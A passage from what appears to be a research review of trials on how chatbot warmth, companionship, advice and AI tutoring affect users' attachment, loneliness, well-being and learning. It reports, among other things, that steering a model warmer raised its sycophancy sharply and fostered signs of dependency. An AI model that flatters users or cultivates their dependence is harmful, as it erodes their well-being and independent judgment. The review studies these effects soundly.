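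The vector also changed the model's score on tests of sycophancy, which rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Because warmer versions were also more flattering, the trial cannot separate people's response to warmth from their response to flattery.

### Four weeks against a single session

For the main trial, the team recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant received one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also assigned the topic, either the participant's emotional and personal life or British policy, and randomized whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

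In a second trial, the researchers gave 1,506 other people from the same pool one session of 30 to 40 minutes and questioned them again about a month later. They randomly assigned the dose in this trial too, but they did not randomly assign people to one session or four weeks, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

Engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5. At the full dose of 1, people liked the model less and became less attached to it. The team compares this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

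If the curve holds for other models, a developer who toned down an extremely warm chatbot could make users more attached to it. To see where current products lie on the curve, the researchers had another language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, between ordinary Llama and the peak, and that scores had been rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

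### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting can also diverge in people who use a chatbot.

The researchers measured liking after every conversation, using sliders from 0 to 100 for how likeable and how engaging the model was. They measured wanting weekly, by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0).

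| Measure | Average lead of the warm versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points | Lead fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth |
| Helpful | 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero | Lead stayed stable |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness that conversations had ended | 6.0 points | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer versions |

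Participants enjoyed the warm versions a little less with each session and felt less understood by them, yet they became sadder at the end of the week. Fading novelty need not be a problem in a friendship if the sense of being understood deepens, but that did not happen here. Users of the warm versions still felt more understood, on average, than users of the cold ones.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, which makes it harder to interpret. In the first three weeks, participants knew they would talk to the model again on Monday. In the fourth, the conversations were over for good, so the same statement described a bigger loss. The increase may reflect this change as well as an attachment that had grown week by week. Losing access is still a real test of attachment, and the warm versions had the higher average across the month.

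To avoid relying on questionnaires alone, the researchers let participants choose at the end between finishing immediately and spending extra time, for no extra pay, saying goodbye to the model. About 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of use as after a single session, and people who said goodbye had reported much more sadness. But the warm versions as a group did not draw significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because the coldest version also drew many. The goodbyes are therefore less clear evidence of a dose effect than the questionnaire results.

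The warm versions also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the single-session trial, the team found no such effect a month later. After four weeks, users of the warm versions were also about five points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, while a single session had no detectable effect on this belief. These differences suggest that the effects build up with repeated use, but a single session might also have had effects that faded before the follow-up.

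Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals. They fitted a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant and sorted people by the direction of the two:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

The team describes falling liking with rising wanting as a signal that dependency is forming. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. The figure was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed policy with a cold one. Most of these people may not be clinically dependent. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a very slight fall in enjoyment and a very slight rise in sadness are enough. The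 unusual final week also pushes the wanting trend upwards for many participants.

The subject of conversation also affected reliance. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month. Fang and colleagues found slightly lower dependence after personal conversations, but both results can be right because the trials used different measures and comparison groups. Kirk and colleagues' measure included acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, which people have little reason to do after debating British policy. The MIT and OpenAI trial used a scale of emotional need, and its comparison group could also talk about personal matters.

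### No measurable gain in well-being

Before and after the month, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. For loneliness and social contact, they used the same two scales as Fang and colleagues. They combined all the answers into a score for emotional health and a score for social health.

The warm versions improved mood right after a conversation but had no measurable effect on the emotional or social health scores. The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, the estimate was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects over four weeks. Neither trial showed that a warmer or more expressive chatbot changes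 loneliness within a month, although the second was more likely to detect such a change.

People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To learn whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had one session. Emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations higher after a month of policy conversations and about the same after a month of personal ones. They suggest that the time spent on personal conversations could have gone to something more beneficial.

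That interpretation depends on comparing the two trials, but participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. It is also hard to reconcile with the team's broader statement that four weeks of AI use had no discernible benefit, since the policy group did better than the single-session group. There is stronger evidence that making the chatbot warmer did not improve psychosocial health.

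### Whether first ratings overstate later approval

Kirk and colleagues infer from the shrinking lead in engagement that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The figures support this for the size of the lead, which fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 after a month.

The warm versions were still ahead in the twentieth session, however, so a developer who chose the more engaging version would have made the same choice on the first and last days. The error matters when a developer weighs engagement against a drawback such as additional flattery, which a company might accept for 11 points of engagement but not for 4.

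Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the cold versions. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, which over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth comes to:

warm: −0.17 × 19 ≈ −3.2 points

cold: +0.19 × 19 ≈ +3.6 points

The warm versions thus show something like a novelty effect, and the cold ones something like a primacy effect. First ratings overstated later enjoyment of the warm versions by only about three points in 100 and understated later enjoyment of the cold ones by slightly more. If both trends continued in a straight line, the warm versions' lead would vanish after about 11 more sessions. But such adjustment often levels off, and the trial ended too early to show whether it would here.

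People rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful both at the start and a month later, so helpfulness ratings did not have this problem. Developers might avoid some of the bias by asking raters how helpful a reply was separately from how much they enjoyed it. This may not work for every topic, because helpfulness ratings fell faster over the month in personal conversations than in policy debates.

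The trial's results also apply only indirectly to training. Each person in the main trial rated only the version they used, whereas RLHF raters usually compare two replies, often on behalf of other users. A direct test would be to train one model on ratings from first sessions and another on ratings from twentieth sessions, then compare what people think of each.

Even the rating after the twentieth session is immediate, so the trial shows how immediate ratings change over repeated sessions, but not how they compare with ratings made in hindsight.

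### What four paid weeks can show about years of chosen use

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks, and fixed the schedule. This makes the chatbot versions easier to compare, because every group had nearly the same amount of conversation and dropout did not differ between groups.

Fixing how long participants talk to a chatbot each day prevents most of the choices through which people reveal dependence. A participant limited to ten minutes a day cannot stay up with the chatbot until three in the morning or cancel plans with a friend for it. Finishing the month is also weak evidence of attachment, because participants had a financial reason to finish. Outside a trial, people who tire of a chatbot can stop using it, so people who became attached will make up a larger share of those still using it after a year than of everyone who tried it.

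Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, an average of 5.32 minutes a day for 28 days totals about 149 minutes. Someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour a day reaches 200 minutes on the fourth day.

An effect too slow for either trial to detect could still become large. Suppose a warm chatbot lowered emotional health by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After one month, the loss would lie well inside the interval Kirk and colleagues found. At the same rate, it would reach 0.6 standard deviations after five years, a substantial decline. It could equally level off after two months. A four-week trial cannot distinguish between these cases, and a slow gain would be just as hard to detect.

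The trials could miss rare harm. Participants could press a button to report harm during any conversation, but they used it only for technical faults. Even if none of the 1,996 people who started the sessions came to harm, the rule of three would exclude only harm rates above about 1 in 665. Both trials also report averages for broad groups of adults, and an average can stay level while a few vulnerable people get much worse.

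Kirk and colleagues last measured the four-week group on the final day, just after the participants lost access to the model. Another questionnaire a few weeks later could have shown whether the sadness lasted and whether people who said they would seek AI companionship had done so.

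## Trials that compare chatbot use with doing without

To learn whether talking to a chatbot affects people's lives, researchers need a control group that spends the time differently. In recent trials, control groups have carried on as usual, played word games, kept a diary, texted a stranger, chatted about hobbies or waited for access to an app. The trials' results differ on whether chatbots help, partly because their control groups did different things.

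### A daily personal conversation

The largest of these trials ran in France in early 2026. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial included 12,365 adults, according to the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

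The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often, and Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time with friends and family. They rated the conversations as enjoyable, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have missed these effects.

The team did not predict whether the effect would be good or bad in its plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), which it wrote three weeks before the conversations began. It wrote that daily conversations might help people work through their worries or keep them dwelling on their problems, and might make people readier to see friends or take the place of friends. The results fit the worse possibility in each pair. Fréget told Fortune that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong rumination, leaving someone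 slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend. The trial cannot confirm this, because the researchers never saw the conversations.

The plan also limited the team's freedom to pick striking results. The primary outcomes were life satisfaction, loneliness and mood, and the secondary ones included meals alone and meetings with friends. The team grouped the outcomes into three families. Within each family, it planned to apply the Romano–Wolf correction, which raises the p-values to allow for the number of outcomes tested. The MIT and OpenAI trial's weak result for personal conversations shows why this correction is useful.

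The French trial was large enough to detect very small differences, so the direction of its effects is clearer than their importance. The team planned for 10,000 participants, expected 8,000 to finish, and calculated an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on its 0–10 scale, that is 0.12 points. Nobody would notice such a change in one person, but it could matter across millions of users or if it kept growing after the month ended.

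The team planned to analyse the people who answered both surveys, then check the effect of dropout by filling in missing answers with averages and by calculating Lee bounds, which show how far unequal dropout could distort a result. Suppose 85% of one group and 80% of the other answer the last survey. The first group then includes some people who would have dropped out if assigned to the second, but nobody knows who they are. Researchers remove that surplus once from the top of the first group's scores and once from the bottom, and the two results are the limits of the plausible effect. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout did not differ between the groups.

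According to the trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the control group could keep using AI, including for personal conversations. The trial therefore measured the effect of being asked to talk to AI daily, which probably understates the effect of the conversations themselves. The group asked to do this also had to spend time each day on their feelings, goals and concerns. If dwelling on problems lowers people's mood, a paper diary on the same subjects might have lowered it too.

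### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants, one group for 14 days and the other for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device. This design will become more useful as fewer people remain who have never used a chatbot.

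Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and two weeks after the ban ended the difference was 0.16. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but their mood, broader well-being and time spent working did not differ from the control group's.

These participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the chatbot replaces small requests that bring people together, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Some participants described this, but only 7.7% of the comments from the 14-day group explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would have asked an AI.

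People in the American trial who gave up AI became less lonely, which agrees with the French finding that people who added AI conversations became lonelier. But the American evidence is fragile, because 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. The bonuses may explain this gap, since people who kept to the 14-day ban earned $80 and the control group's bonus was $5.71.

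A rough version of Lee's method shows how much the difference in dropout could matter. The surplus in the 14-day group is (85.9 − 74.3) ÷ 85.9, or 13.5% of those who finished. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing the loneliest 13.5% lowers the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations, and removing the least lonely 13.5% raises it by the same amount. Either shift is larger than the estimated effect. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic and applies only to the last survey, whereas the main estimate uses five. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the people who finished to make up for those who left, and the result was similar to their main estimate.

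### Word games, diaries and strangers

A chatbot might also affect people simply by taking up time they would otherwise spend with others. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) controlled for this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* by giving both groups a solitary task. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle.

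The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire score for belonging and relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they did not score significantly higher on social health.

Only 155 people finished, or about 78 in each group. The trial therefore had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, by the formula *n* = 16 ÷ *d*². The American trial's effect on loneliness was less than a quarter of that, so the lack of a significant difference in this trial does not contradict that result.

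UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that also compared a chatbot with a human texting partner. Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted Sam, a chatbot designed to behave like a supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Students who chatted with Sam felt less negative afterwards than those who wrote in the journal.

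The effect on loneliness was different. It fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% both among those who texted Sam and among those who kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot's result therefore depends on the comparison:

against the students' own starting point: 2% less lonely

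against the journal: 2 − 2 = 0

against another student: 2 − 9 = −7 percentage points

The first line is the least informative, because loneliness may fall anyway as new students settle in. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot, but it may have declined without the chatbot too.

The third line compares the chatbot with more than a human's text messages. The human pairs also met in person, as Metko notes in the newsletter BrainPost, and each student gained a possible friend at the same university. After the study, students paired with another person were the most likely to keep up the routine. These are advantages of human company, but they make it hard to tell whether a human's messages were better than Sam's. With about 99 students in each group, the trial could also have missed a small advantage of the chatbot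 over the journal.

Earlier experiments had more favourable results. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. They measured loneliness around each session, and in one experiment repeated the sessions for a week. People may well feel less lonely just after a friendly conversation but be as lonely as before two weeks later.

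### Twenty minutes of advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute studied advice rather than companionship in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model had different instructions for each group. A ninth group served as the control and talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, and dropout did not differ detectably between the groups.

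Of the people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. These figures do not show how many people acted differently because of the chatbot, since it probably advised some of them to do what they already intended to do. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a group with the same problems who received no advice, or advice from another source.

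People may also misremember their behaviour or give the answer they think researchers want. Still, the share who reported following advice did not fall detectably when the stakes were higher, and it stayed above 60% for the most consequential advice. Of the three subjects, careers had the lowest rate, at 64.8%.

Well-being rose briefly after the conversations, but it rose less among people who got advice on a problem than among those who chatted about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, the advice group scored 0.09 units lower on a measure that combined several questionnaires. Two to three weeks later, the initial rise had faded in both groups and neither had a detectable advantage. The difference was then 0.02 units, with an interval from 0.07 below the hobby group to 0.04 above it.

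At the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 units more than those who ignored it. This difference does not show that the advice worked, because people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who did not, by 0.17 units. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better, whatever the suggestions are about.

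Without the control group, Luettgau and colleagues might also have blamed the advice for declines in mental health. In every group, roughly 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety. The lack of difference between groups applies to unusually safe advice, however, because software replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply.

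### Apps designed to improve mental health

Two trials of specialised apps had clearly favourable results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports a six-week trial in which 486 college students either received an app called Flourish or went on a waiting list. Students with the app reported better mood and less loneliness than those on the list, and the app protected them against declines in mindfulness and in their general sense of flourishing.

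The second trial, reported in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026), was larger and longer. Its participants were 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Half received free access to an app called Mindsurf, and the other half received access after six months. Mindsurf combines a chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. It is based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood.

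Mental health, averaged over surveys at one, two and six months, was 0.29 standard deviations better in the group with the app than in the control group. In the app group, 50% had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% in the control group. Severe depression and anxiety were also less common. Women with the app slept about ten minutes longer, missed slightly less work and felt less isolated. Economists and mental health experts had forecast less than half the benefit found at two months.

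The benefit lasted even though most women stopped using the app. The share using it fell from 82% in the first week to 10% in week 26, and total use over six months averaged 242 minutes. Angelucci and colleagues tested whether continued use mattered by extending access from three months to six for a random half of the app users. Those women used the app 39% more but gained no additional benefit. The benefit probably lasted because users learned habits early and kept them, since they reported doing more breathing exercises and keeping a more regular sleep routine.

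The app also raised the share of women who had seen a therapist in the previous month by 35%. The team interprets this as evidence that feeling better makes it easier to seek treatment, but some women in the control group may have put off therapy because they expected to get the app. Either way, therapy explained at most 5% of the gain in mental health.

Of the women in the trial, 95% answered the survey at one month, 94% at two months and 82% at six months, with no sign that dropout differed between the two groups. To test whether the women were reporting improvement to please the researchers, the team told a random subset the study's main hypothesis. The app's measured effect was no larger in that subset. The control group knew it was waiting, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the app's methods from the encouragement of receiving help. It also cannot show how much of the benefit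 came from the chatbot, because the treatment group received the whole app.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Chatbot group | Control group | Result for the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations for 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier, less satisfied with life |
| Zhao and colleagues | AI as usual after one day off | No AI for 14 days | Lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations |
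| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika for 21 days | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| British Columbia students | Daily texts with Sam for 14 days | Journal, or texts with a student | Like the journal, lonelier than with a student |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation about a problem | One conversation about hobbies | No difference in well-being after 2–3 weeks |
| Flourish | App for six weeks | Waiting list | Better mood, less lonely |
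| Angelucci and colleagues | App for three or six months | Waiting list | Mental health better by 0.29 standard deviations |

The control group determines which effects a trial can detect. Suppose chatbots make people lonelier only by taking ten minutes a day from time with friends. A trial would find harm if its control group carried on as usual, but no difference if the control group played word games that took the same ten minutes. Similarly, a trial that compares advice with a chat about hobbies can't detect effects that the two conversations share. The French result and the null result for Replika could therefore both be correct, even if the Replika trial had been large enough to detect a small effect.

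Each comparison is useful for a different decision. Someone deciding whether to start chatting with an AI every day needs a comparison with life as usual. A university choosing between a chatbot and a program that pairs new students with each other needs a comparison with a human peer. A waiting list is a reasonable control for a health service whose patients would otherwise get nothing, but it would exaggerate the benefit to patients who could have had a therapist or a good self-help book.

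The type of chatbot matters too. Sam was designed as a supportive friend and Replika as a companion, but neither reduced loneliness more than its solitary alternative. Mindsurf taught users things to do after they closed the app. This suggests that teaching skills helps more than providing company, but no trial here randomly assigned people to one or the other. The favourable result in Mexico also came from distressed women who had responded to advertisements about emotional well-being. They had more room to improve than the French adults, many of whom were probably neither distressed nor looking for help. The women with the worst mental health at the start gained the most.

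All of these trials rely mainly on self-reports from participants who knew what they had been asked to do. A French participant who believed that AI isolates people might have given gloomier answers after a month of using it, and an American who expected to feel better without it might have reported feeling better. Counts of dinners eaten alone are harder to bias than a loneliness score, though they are also self-reported. The Mexican team tested whether participants answered to please them, which is the most direct check in this group. A similar test would make the French and American trials more convincing.

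The trials' different lengths explain less of the difference in their results. After one week, Mindsurf users were already more likely than the control group to report being happy, so the benefit did not take six months to appear. A longer follow-up would matter more for the French trial. Its last survey came at the end of the 28 days, so the trial did not measure whether the added loneliness persisted once people were free to stop.

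Despite these differences, the trials most consistently suggest that a good mood right after a chat is poor evidence of a lasting benefit. In France, people enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier. In British Columbia, a chatbot improved students' mood but reduced loneliness no more than a journal did. Well-being rose after the British advice sessions, but the gain faded within three weeks. Kirk and colleagues also found that warmer chatbots improved mood after a conversation but not emotional health over a month.

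There is also good evidence that a structured app can help distressed people who want support, at least compared with waiting. The evidence that general-purpose chatbots make people lonelier is weaker. The French and American trials both suggest that they do, but the American effect is small and could be distorted by attrition, and the French trial combined AI use with daily reflection on personal problems. A trial could separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the reflection by assigning people to discuss the same subjects with a chatbot, a diary or a friend, or to carry on as usual.

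## Tests of what users can do once the model is taken away

Kirk and colleagues measured how people felt when their conversations with a chatbot ended. Researchers can also measure what people can do without the model. In an unaided test, some participants first practise or work with a model while a control group does so without one, and then everyone attempts the same task alone. The test score depends less on how people describe themselves than a loneliness questionnaire does.

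### Why practice scores can mislead

People learn by solving exercises, so they may learn little if a model supplies the answers. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) applies two findings about memory to mathematics tutors: people remember more when they recall material than when they reread it, and more when they spread their practice out. Reading a model's solution is closer to rereading than to recalling, so a student's practice scores can rise while the student learns less than they would have by working through the problems.

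Researchers need both scores. The score with the model shows what people can produce when they have it, and some workers have it all day. Without that score, a useful tool such as a pocket calculator might look harmful. The unaided score shows how people would manage without the model and gives some idea of whether they could spot its mistakes.

### Two mathematics tutors in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in autumn 2023. PNAS published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. About 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on exercises and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

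The groups differed only in the practice period. The control classes had just their books and notes. Other classes also had either GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with safeguards. Teachers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints but not the answer. In the table, the figure for each tutor is the control group's average plus that tutor's estimated effect.

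| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by a relative 17%, or 5.4 points out of 100 (about 0.2 standard deviations). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged, so its safeguards prevented the harm without producing a benefit. The standard error makes an exam gain of more than about two points unlikely.

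Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT Base harmed students mainly because they asked it for solutions instead of working them out. The team also tested whether students had learned its mistakes, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. They compared problems on which it often made errors with problems on which it rarely did. Its logical errors lowered practice scores sharply but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems.

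The grading may have encouraged students to copy answers, because practice scores counted towards their final grades, as exam scores did. Students with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Because the exam came straight after practice, the trial does not show how much students remembered weeks later.

### Programmers learning a new library

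In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. The other half had only web search and the instructions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could.

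The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on quiz questions about debugging. The typical control participant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and may have learned from fixing them.

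Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the control group's average. These groups are very small and the participants chose how to work, so the scores may reflect differences between the people rather than how they used the assistant.

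The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. With 26 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.78 standard deviations or more, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The measured gap was 0.74, compared with 1.7 in a pilot with 20 people.

In the first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this problem by moving to a platform that allowed screen recording. Keeping the control group away from AI would be much harder in a trial that lasted for months.

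### Giving up sooner

Correct answers do not remove the problem, although a better model would make fewer mistakes than the old ones used in both trials. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the right answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

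Part of that gap arose because the team excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a threshold that anyone with the assistant could meet by copying its answers. The analysis kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, so the control group had probably lost more of its weakest members.

In the second trial, the researchers excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Researchers should therefore base exclusions on measurements taken before the treatment.

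In the second trial, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had scored similarly beforehand, but on only three easy problems, and people had again chosen how to use the assistant. Some may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant midway through a task that paid a flat fee. The 15-minute session shows that assistance can reduce effort immediately afterwards, but not whether people become less persistent over a year.

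### Essays and brain recordings over four months

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) followed 54 people for longer. For three sessions, 18 people wrote essays with a language model, 18 with a search engine and 18 without tools. In a fourth session, people who had used the model wrote without it, and people who had written without tools used the model. Only 18 of the 54 took part in that session, so the study tested fewer than 18 people after taking the model away.

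The team used electroencephalography (EEG) to measure how closely electrical signals from different points on the scalp were linked. These links were weakest in the people who used the model, and some remained weaker when those people wrote without it in the fourth session. Model users also had trouble quoting from their own essays. The team saw this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up as people rely on the model.

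Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more cautious reading of the study. They calculate that its design would need about 159 people. The EEG analysis used up to 1,000 statistical tests, enough to produce about 50 significant results by chance, and the original paper did not clearly explain how it corrected for this. Weaker links between electrodes can also mean that people shifted their attention, changed strategy or felt less motivated.

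The behavioural results also have problems. The paper's results section and discussion contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Participants also returned to essay topics they had already written about, so familiarity may have affected how they wrote. And people naturally find it hard to quote a sentence that a model wrote for them, so quoting accuracy is a poor measure of how well they write.

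The study cannot show that people became worse writers, because the model users wrote no unaided essays before they started using the model. The sessions were spread over four months, which is not the same as four months of daily use. In *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study cannot show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term.

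### Tests a week or more later

A few trials have tested participants after a delay. The column *AI Didn't Break Learning; It Removed the Need to Try* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 120 students at a Brazilian university. Those who had studied with ChatGPT scored about 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite after a shorter delay. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. AI made little difference to the first essays, but a week later, writing without it, the AI group produced essays with better style and relevance than the control group's.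 The improvement in writing was larger among students who had used AI to explain concepts.

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) describes another favourable trial, with 334 university students. Access to an AI tutor raised exam performance by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone. Students who had to read by themselves first, as a safeguard, did worse than those who could use the tutor throughout.

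These results need not contradict the Turkish ones. The Turkish students could ask the model to do the exercises that were meant to train them. Students learning from a text can ask a model to explain a difficult passage, but they still have to understand the explanation. The rewards also differed, since practice scores counted towards the Turkish students' grades. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require a trial that varies the type of material and the rewards.

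The largest trial with a delayed test involved more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned them to practise mathematics on a computer with or without AI help. They separately randomized who had to master each skill, by getting three answers right in a row, before moving on. Students with AI got through fewer questions but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. A test a week later covered both what they had practised and what they had not. The mastery rule alone did not improve results on that test, even though more students reached three in a row. Combining the rule with AI gave the most encouraging results.

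Other studies of guided tutoring give smaller or less certain gains:

| Study | What happened during practice | What happened without help |
|---|---|---|
| *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) | A tutor that asked guiding questions led students to the right answer after 64% of their errors | 9 points higher than with explanations alone, but only on the kind of question they had practised |
| *Beyond Access* (2026), in a statistics course | Guided AI use gave no consistent advantage | 14 points higher on the final exam than without AI, with an interval from −3 to 31 |
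| *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), on mathematical proofs | Homework scores rose for whichever group had the tutor | No gain on exams |

The first result barely reached significance, and the team had predicted no benefit. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that AI tutors can teach under the right conditions. However, it finds much thinner evidence for lasting learning that carries over to new problems than for immediate gains in performance.

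### What changed across millions of exercises

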